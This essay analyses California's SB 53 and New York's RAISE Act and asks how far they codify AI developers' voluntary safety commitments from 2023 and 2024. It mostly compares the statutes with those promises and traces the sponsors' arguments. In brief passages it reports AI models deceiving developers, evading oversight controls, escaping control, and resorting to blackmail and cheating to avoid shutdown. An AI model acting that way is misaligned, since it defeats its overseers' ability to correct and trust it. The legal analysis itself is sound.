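# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that enforce AI developers' own voluntary safety commitments

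## The two laws and the promises behind them

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Each requires the largest developers of such models to write, publish and follow a document describing how they test for and address catastrophic risks. Each lets the state's attorney general seek financial penalties from a developer that does not comply. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

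Some of the companies the laws cover had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen organisations promised to do so. The sponsors of both bills argued that the bills only made binding what the largest developers had already promised to do.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable foundation models of its day, but both laws define it more precisely, by the amount of computation used in training. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning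 and other later training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of New York's law as amended, contains the same definition.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) warned that the computation needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training grows more efficient. For this reason, SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year.

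The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies in practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Both laws centre on the safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. The statutes call it a "frontier AI framework". Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model against the threshold, and commits to particular safeguards if the model reaches it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied its framework, which called for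 protections named ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The laws cover only "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring software, deepfakes and job losses fall outside this definition.

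### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised that their own staff and outsiders would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They did not promise to write a safety framework.

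In May 2024, ten months after the White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). All seven of the White House companies signed, as did Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The signatories agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a risk as intolerable. They committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. They also reaffirmed, as current best practice, much of what the White House companies had promised in 2023.

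Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its own framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The others now had a deadline, and more frameworks appeared around the French summit of February 2025. That June, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that many US companies had published frameworks with thresholds meant to trigger concrete action, but that only time would show whether real accountability matched the declarations.

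Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking either set of promises. Each company chose its own thresholds, designed its own tests, and could rewrite its framework at any time, although the Seoul signatories agreed to explain any change in their approach publicly.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to legislate came before the Seoul summit and asked for much more. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. In its original form, as Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, recounts, the bill would have made developers determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before they released it. The version that reached the governor covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Assembly committee's staff, it would have

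- required safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely;
- barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- made developers hire outside auditors, to standards set by a new state board;
- exposed a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage to penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences.

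Technology trade groups fought the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, echoed their concerns. The legislature still passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored where a model was used, but he did not oppose compulsion as such. In his veto message, which the committee's analysis reproduces at length, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He asked for a law with a better evidence base.

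To get one, he turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. Its principle was "trust but verify," meaning that policy should draw on developers' expertise, since they know their own technology better than anyone, but outsiders must be able to check their claims.

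The case for verification rested partly on history and partly on measurement. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to tobacco companies that suppressed research on smoking and energy companies that did not fully disclose their internal research on climate change, though they did not attribute the same motives to AI developers. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for transparency about risk mitigation was 31 percent. The researchers therefore favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They also observed that competition may discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks, and that policy could give companies a reason to follow through on the frameworks they had already published. The sponsors would later use similar reasoning.

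The early version of SB 53, which Wiener had introduced in January 2025, dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported, he amended it into a transparency bill that would require large developers to publish safety protocols. MultiState suggested in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the report may have encouraged him to go ahead. Further amendments in early September narrowed the bill, including by cutting the maximum penalty and dropping a requirement for independent audits. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

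### New York's path

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, before California enacted SB 53 and five days before the California working group published its final report. That version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill then waited six months for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, so it became law after SB 53.

By December 2025, California had already enacted SB 53. Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text of the New York bill with California's or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the California text and kept several of his own provisions. The two sides carried it out through a chapter amendment, a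 New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill as passed on the understanding that the legislature will then amend it on agreed terms. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it cleared the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

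Although it is called an amendment, the second bill repealed the article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with a new one. The RAISE Act that will bind developers in January 2027 differs substantially from the one the legislature passed in June 2025, so a sponsor's 2025 statement about the bill may not be true of the law today.

### What the laws require today

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and handling of models used only in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of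 risk from internal use. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a shorter report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report them. Under the penalty section, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the attorney general may sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

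New York's law now imposes the same framework duty as California's, covering the same ten subjects, and requires nearly the same reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the remaining differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules, and large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with that office and pay a share of its costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law has no whistleblower provisions.

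Neither law tells a developer where to set its thresholds or which safeguards are good enough. According to the Assembly committee's staff, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Each company therefore writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller developers have duties but don't face those penalties.

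### Two claims

In SB 53, California's legislature found that voluntary frameworks are an "industry best practice" among the major developers, but that not every developer reports consistently or sufficiently. New York's law repeats this finding almost word for word. Brookings similarly concluded that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

Testing whether the laws codify the companies' promises means comparing the texts. A law could require less than the companies promised, or require things they never promised. The answer also depends on which promises one considers, because the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a company's own framework differ in content.

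The other claim, which is about politics and harder to test, is that the already-promised argument (that the bill deserves support because it requires only what developers have already promised to do) weakened the industry's opposition. Industry opposition was milder in 2025 than in 2024. Lima-Strong reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that Meta and OpenAI responded politely once it was law, although trade groups had still urged Newsom to veto it. But SB 53 was also much smaller than SB 1047, it followed a report that the governor had commissioned, and its supporters could also use the danger argument, which rests on warnings from AI developers and researchers that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Any of these might have softened the opposition without the already-promised argument.

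## What the sponsors said, from 2024 to 2026

The sponsors made the argument that AI developers had already promised to do what the laws require in press releases, interviews, an opinion article and finally the text of the laws. Their wording varied, and some versions assume that the companies were keeping their promises while others assume that they were not.

### California in 2025

On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The same day the advocacy group Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's three co-sponsors, issued a release in support. In California, co-sponsors are outside organisations that formally back a bill. Encode wrote that SB 53 "codifies voluntary commitments previously made by the largest AI developers", naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this would level the playing field. Economic Security California Action,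 another co-sponsor, used nearly the same words.

Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote much the same in September, the week after the legislature passed the bill. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, it credited the same four companies with commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and wrote that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". It said the purpose was to create a level playing field and more accountability across the industry.

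Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, described the mechanism more precisely when the committee approved the bill in July. Developers would define their own safety protocols and publish them, she said, "and then they will have to follow them", as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The statute works as she described, so the state enforces whatever a company writes in its framework once the law applies. That may be more or less than the company promised in 2023 and 2024, though Wiener's office described the law as enforcing those earlier promises.

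### New York in 2025

The New York sponsors, Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate, made the argument from the week their bill passed onward. ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* quotes Gounardes's June 2025 release, in which he wrote that many major companies had voluntarily committed to create safety plans but no law required them to. He said writing the protections into law would leave no company with an incentive to cut corners.

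Bores told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association that also publishes news, that the RAISE Act largely sought to replicate the promises companies had made under the Biden administration and at the Seoul summit, such as safety plans and red teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave). He said the companies' behaviour "didn't add up to those commitments" and added, "We're holding them to even less than what they promised".

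In August the two sponsors pointed to the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), Gounardes and Bores argued that the signatures disproved the claim that leading developers could not comply with rules like theirs. The signatures are weaker evidence of willingness than the White House or Seoul promises, because the Code accompanies a binding statute, the EU AI Act. A company may sign because that is the easiest way to satisfy a law it would have preferred not to have. The signatures are still adequate evidence that the duties are feasible.

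By November Bores was running for Congress, and a political action committee backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, was campaigning against him. He replied on CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", according to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025). He was describing the June 2025 version of the bill, which prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law as amended in 2026 does not include that prohibition.

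### The argument in steps

None of the sponsors set the argument out in full. Put together, their statements amount to this:

1. The largest AI developers have publicly promised to test their most capable models for severe risks and to write, publish and follow a safety framework.
2. The bill requires them to do only this, or less.
3. Nothing compels a developer to keep the promise, and competition gives it a reason not to.
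4. A company has no fair objection to a duty that it has already accepted in public.
5. Therefore the legislature should make the promise binding.

Comparing the texts can show whether the bill requires only what the companies promised. The sponsors never stated the further step, that companies therefore cannot fairly object to the bill, and that step is open to challenge. A company may accept a duty partly because it is voluntary, and because the company can interpret it and revise it as the technology changes. The same duty under a statute brings lawyers, record-keeping and possible lawsuits by the attorney general, which the company may not have agreed to. The AI Alliance, an industry association, objected to the RAISE Act on roughly these lines in June 2025, when it complained to New York's legislative leaders of a compliance bureaucracy that would distract from existing safety work.

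The argument that developers have already promised to do safety testing also depends on a reason to care whether they keep their promises, since a legislature would be unlikely to enforce a trivial one. For safety testing, that reason is the danger the tests are meant to detect, so the argument relies on that danger even when a sponsor doesn't mention it.

### What the sponsors used it for

The sponsors often cited the promises to show that a bill would impose no new burden, in answer to warnings that regulation would kill innovation or drive companies out of the state. If a developer had already promised to test its models, they argued, a law requiring the tests should add little work and give it no reason to move. The argument in the statement about the European Code was similar, that companies could bear the duties in New York because they had accepted similar ones in Europe.

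The sponsors also appealed to companies that keep their word. The California releases used the phrase "level playing field" to mean that a careful developer should not lose business to a careless one. Bores gave an example in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, written after Newsom had signed SB 53 and while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's signature. Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then spends only three months testing its next model, and both companies later cut their testing to two months and then one. Neither company wants a dangerous product, but each shortens its tests because the other did. A legal minimum would stop this process at a level both can accept.

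The example assumes that the law sets a minimum amount of testing, but neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act does. A company under pressure can still amend its framework to require less testing, but it must do so openly and may not skip tests the framework describes. That could slow the race Bores describes, since rivals and the public would see each cut.

Bores also argued that promises alone do not work. In the same article, he wrote that these companies "have failed to meet voluntary commitments" and had undercut each other on safety to ship faster. As evidence, he said that AI labs had shortened their safety evaluations, but he did not name any. Researchers who have scored companies against their commitments offer better evidence of whether companies keep their promises than a sponsor's opinion article does. Wiener made the point more gently in an interview about SB 53, *Scott Wiener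 on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. He said that the public should not trust this industry to regulate itself or to make voluntary commitments, and added that he was not casting aspersions on anyone, since "This is capitalism".

A sponsor can think promises need a penalty without accusing any company of breaking them, because a developer that keeps its word today may abandon it next year under a new chief executive or pressure from a stronger rival. Bores supported this view by analogy with New York's cybersecurity rules. The state imposed security requirements on financial institutions in 2017, and its 2019 SHIELD Act extended data security duties to any business holding New Yorkers' information. The attorney general can sue companies that fall short. Bores said those rules "formalized what responsible companies already do" and that Wall Street stayed in New York.

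The analogy holds for enforcement but is looser for what the laws require. New York requires a business to maintain *reasonable* security, which a court can judge against a standard the business did not write, whereas the final RAISE Act holds developers to their own frameworks.

Bores told IAPP, in close succession, that the bill adds no new burden and that promises alone fail. These claims are consistent only if the burden is measured against what companies promised, not what they do. For a developer that has kept its promises, the bill changes little and adds only paperwork and legal exposure. A developer that has broken them must also spend money on tests it had been skipping. That gives it a reason to fight the bill, but it can't complain about the cost without admitting that it skipped the tests.

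### The findings in both laws

Both legislatures used their findings to answer the objection that there is no need to legislate if companies already do what the bill asks. Findings appear near the start of a law and state the facts and reasons on which the legislature acted. They impose no duties, but they are the nearest thing to an official version of the argument for the law.

California's legislature answered this objection in finding (l) of SB 53, section 1 (AGORA's copy). It agreed that the major developers had made voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting was required because reporting was uneven.

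In the matching passage of the amended RAISE Act, finding 8 on the New York State Senate's site, the legislature wrote "information" and "disclosures" where California's had written "reporting". The New York text dates from January 2026, after Hochul had insisted on something close to California's law. It therefore shows that the two states settled on the same justification, but is not evidence that New York separately examined the companies' behaviour and reached the same view.

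The findings are more cautious than the sponsors' statements. Bores said that companies had failed to meet their commitments, whereas the legislatures found only that reporting was uneven. Neither passage mentions the White House or Seoul commitments, or claims that the law requires no more than the companies had promised. But the concession goes further than the sponsors' usual wording, because it describes the use of frameworks as established practice, not just something the companies had promised.

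It is also unclear whose shortcomings the legislatures had in mind, because the sentence starts with "the major artificial intelligence developers" and moves on to "not all developers". The inadequate reporters might be major developers whose frameworks were thin, in which case the laws correct companies that had made promises. Or they might be other companies that had never published a framework. In that case the laws extend the practice to them, which is the level playing field that Wiener's office and Encode described.

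"Standardized" frameworks cover a common list of ten subjects, which makes them easier to compare. Voluntary promises could not easily provide this, because five companies could each publish a framework and follow it faithfully but cover different subjects.

A company that is keeping its promise now can drop it later. That may be the better reply to the objection, and Wiener had given it in writing a year before, but the findings leave it out.

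### Whether 2025 was a change

Wiener's statements on SB 1047 don't support the idea that SB 53 met milder opposition because he had based his case on AI's dangers in 2024 and turned to developers' promises only in 2025.

Senator Scott Wiener's first release on SB 1047, from February 2024, comes closest to presenting that bill as a way to enforce developers' voluntary commitments. Even so, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* argues mainly from the dangers of AI. It cites warnings from the three most cited researchers in machine learning, and the threat of novel biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Late in the release, it notes that several large California developers had made voluntary commitments, but says experts remained concerned. It also describes the bill's duties as basic precautions "in line with industry-leading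 best practices", which is much like the language the legislature later used in SB 53.

By July 2024, the large labs' voluntary commitments had become prominent in Wiener's case for SB 1047. The state Senate had passed the bill overwhelmingly in May, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* recounts, and two investment firms, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, were telling startup founders that it would hurt them. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) told the firms four times that the large labs had already committed to the safety measures or testing. He used this to answer the claim that companies would leave California. He also wrote that the bill would make the measures law, whereas voluntary commitments "may shift and change" as companies changed leadership and faced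 new competition. He was therefore claiming that the bill imposed no new burden, and also arguing for a penalty, a year before the SB 53 amendments.

The following month Wiener used the same argument in reply to OpenAI, one of the seven White House signatories. OpenAI wrote to him on 21 August 2024 to oppose SB 1047, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow progress and that regulation belonged at the federal level. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", and that SB 1047 asked large labs "to do what they’ve already committed to doing", which was to test their large models for catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes the exchange.

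About a week later, the legislature gave the bill its final votes. In his office's releases on both votes, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener called it a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The wording used in September 2025, including the verb, had thus already appeared thirteen months earlier. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". These 2024 statements include three of the four uses, all but the offer of equal terms. Wiener mentioned competition as a reason that companies might drop their promises, but he did not yet present the law as protection for the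 companies that kept them, as both Encode and his own office did in 2025.

The danger argument continued in 2025. In finding (j) of SB 53, the legislature expressed concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In finding (o), it tied the act to evidence of growing capabilities in the governor's report and in legislative testimony. New York's finding 7 states the general concern without the examples. The outside supporters the campaign quoted were, if anything, more alarmed than before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, had called the risks "very real" in the 2024 releases. In Encode's release, he said they "could threaten us all". Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, cited recent evidence of AI systems resorting to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down.

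Wiener's September 2025 release connects the two arguments, which both rely on the companies' own statements, one about the risks and the other about the remedies. His office quoted the governor's working group on growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next sentence introduces the companies' voluntary commitments with the words "To address these risks", and shortly afterward his office claims that SB 53 codifies them. Elsewhere in the release, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, says that company leaders themselves agree that AI could cause catastrophes, and that the law requires less of them than of sandwich shops.

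The rhetoric therefore changed in emphasis, most clearly in the releases' opening lines. The office's August 2024 releases began with cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime, while its September 2025 release began with transparency requirements, public computing and whistleblowers.

The bill changed much more than Wiener's description of it did. He was already saying "codifies" about SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to penalties tied to the cost of training a model. MultiState reports that he ended one of his messages announcing the amendments to SB 53 with "No liability". An analysis from the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", which is close to the phrase Wiener had used for SB 1047.

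Developers' voluntary commitments had also become more like what the law would require. In his July 2024 letter, Wiener relied on the White House commitments, which did not cover safety frameworks. By the summer of 2025, a sponsor could point to published documents of the kind the bill required. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in September 2024, but they noted that many of their members had supported the White House commitments and said they would support "something similar" as an executive order or a bill the next year.

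In August 2024, sponsors were already arguing that developers had promised to do what the bill required, and they named OpenAI. The argument did not stop the opposition to SB 1047. If it was more effective in 2025, the more likely reason is that it was closer to being true by then.

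## Comparing the promises with the statutes

The companies made their promises in several texts, though the sponsors spoke of them as one. The White House commitments of 2023 did not mention safety frameworks, and each company's own framework is different. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the fairest text to compare with the laws, because in them the companies jointly promised to write, publish and follow a framework, which is the main duty in both statutes.

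The Seoul text and the statutes cover nearly the same subjects, but the laws mostly require a developer to describe what it does about each subject and then do what it described. Neither law includes the companies' strictest promise, to hold back a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold.

### The eight commitments and the ten subjects

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text has a preamble and eight numbered commitments. Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. Section 1421 of New York's law (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) lists the same ten in the same order. The table pairs each commitment with the closest subject, and the last column lists what the companies promised that neither law requires.

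| Seoul commitment | Nearest subject in the statutes | What neither law requires |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Assessing models against capability thresholds; reviewing those assessments when deciding whether to deploy | Assessment before or during training |
| II. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them, and monitor how close a model is | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | A judgement of what is intolerable; reasons and examples; advice from governments |
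| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | Applying mitigations; cybersecurity for unreleased weights | The aim of keeping risks within the thresholds |
| IV. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and do not develop or deploy it if mitigations cannot keep risks below that level | Reviewing whether mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy | The promise not to proceed |
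| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of emerging standards | Incorporating standards and industry best practices; updating the framework | Continued investment |
| VI. Adhere to commitments I to V, and assign roles and resources | Internal governance to ensure implementation | Sufficient resources |
| VII. Be open with the public about implementation, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments | None of the ten, but separate duties to publish the framework, report on new models and send summaries to the state | A general duty to share what the public cannot see |
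| VIII. Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Any account of outside checks on the framework itself or on adherence |

Each commitment has at least a partial counterpart in the statutes, so the sponsors were right about the subject matter. Two of the ten statutory subjects have no clear source in the Seoul text: how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages risk from models it uses in-house, including a model that evades the controls meant to oversee it. The companies promised to assess risk "across the AI lifecycle", which might include internal use, but they did not mention it specifically.

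### What the laws carried over

The laws kept the main parts of a safety framework (thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and publication), but most of them in a looser form.

Under the Seoul commitments, a threshold was the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated it. Companies undertook to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. Under the statutes, a threshold is whatever the developer uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer therefore needs a threshold for identifying dangerous capabilities, but not one at which it would refuse to proceed. The statutes are also looser on mitigations. The Seoul companies aimed to keep risks within their thresholds, whereas under the statutes a developer describes how it applies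 safeguards in response to its assessments and decides how much is enough.

In commitment VIII, the companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessment, and the laws also leave outside assessment optional. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and, when it releases a model, report the extent of their involvement, which may be none. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a client alert from the law firm Steptoe, reads SB 53 this way and advises that companies that do not meet the listed criteria must publicly report how they fall short. On this point the laws require less than the White House commitments, in which seven companies promised that outsiders would test their models before release.

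The laws match the promises most closely on publication, and are stricter in places. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The statutes let a developer make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, without weighing the public benefit. But the developer must describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reasons for them permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

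When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. These can go in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, so the requirement may add little work for companies that already write one. In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, the companies also affirmed that publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations is a current best practice. The laws require every frontier developer to state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but they don't require reporting on capabilities and limitations beyond the catastrophic-risk summaries.

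Much of the Seoul text already consisted of promises to describe, so the laws did not simply turn promises to act into duties to describe. The companies agreed to "set out" thresholds, "articulate" how they would choose mitigations and "explain" the role of outsiders. Their few promises to act were to assess their models, keep investing in safety methods, adhere to the other commitments, and stop if they could not control the risk. The laws enforce adherence to each company's own framework, not to the Seoul text.

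Commentators with different views of regulation have agreed that SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of SB 1047, described SB 53's primary goal as making companies explain publicly how they approach certain issues, and considered it less onerous because it has no rules on how companies develop models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether regulation centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. Because the low scores compare the law with ideal principles, they are not evidence that it falls short of what the companies promised.

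### What the laws added

The companies had promised in the Seoul preamble to "work toward information sharing", but not to report accidents to a government. Both laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to a state office. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision until someone was hurt. The Assembly committee's staff listed this limit among the concessions the sponsors made to opponents. The only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm is a model's deception of its developer.

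The Seoul commitments include a promise to share sensitive detail with trusted bodies. Both laws make that promise more definite by requiring large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records requests.

Both laws prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Previously, a company could break a voluntary promise and deny it, but now the denial can be a violation.

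California added protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An employee who sues has to show, on the balance of the evidence, that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. The committee's staff noted that an earlier version of the bill covered contractors as well.

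New York added a registration requirement. Section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a large frontier developer to file a statement naming its offices, major owners and three contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of what the state spends on administering the law. The state may charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file.

Most of these additions help a state check whether a developer has kept its commitments, so they fit the sponsors' claim to be enforcing promises, but they fit less well with the claim that the laws add no burden. Bores's November 2025 statement that the RAISE Act only put the companies' commitments into law was incomplete even for the amended version, since no company had promised in Seoul to file ownership details with a financial regulator or pay for its own supervision.

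### What the laws left out

The statutes' biggest omission is the last sentence of commitment IV. The companies agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The nearest statutory duty is to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy". A developer could carry out that review, conclude that its safeguards were inadequate, and release the model anyway without violating either law, unless its framework promised otherwise.

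New York's 2026 amendment removed the nearest equivalent, the ban on models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* had listed that ban among the key differences between the two bills. The only outright bar on deploying a model left in either law is in New York's registration section, which prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee.

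The laws also cover a narrower range of risks. The Seoul companies promised to deal with "severe risks" but did not define the term. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is limited to single incidents that cause very heavy casualties or property damage. It excludes harm from information already publicly available in similar form, and harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed. Both laws define a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A company whose published framework also covers lesser harms could therefore argue that the attorney general cannot enforce the parts on lesser harms.

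Several promises in the Seoul preamble have no counterpart in the laws, including those to provide tools that help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, give outsiders incentives to find vulnerabilities, and research the societal risks of frontier AI. These promises have little to do with catastrophic incidents, and the sponsors did not usually cite them.

The promises and the laws also cover different companies. More organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories by February 2025, according to the British government's page. The laws apply to companies based on their computing power and revenue, so a large developer must now write a framework even if it never signed. A signatory with revenue of $500 million or less is still bound only by its voluntary promise to write one.

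### The duty to follow one's own framework

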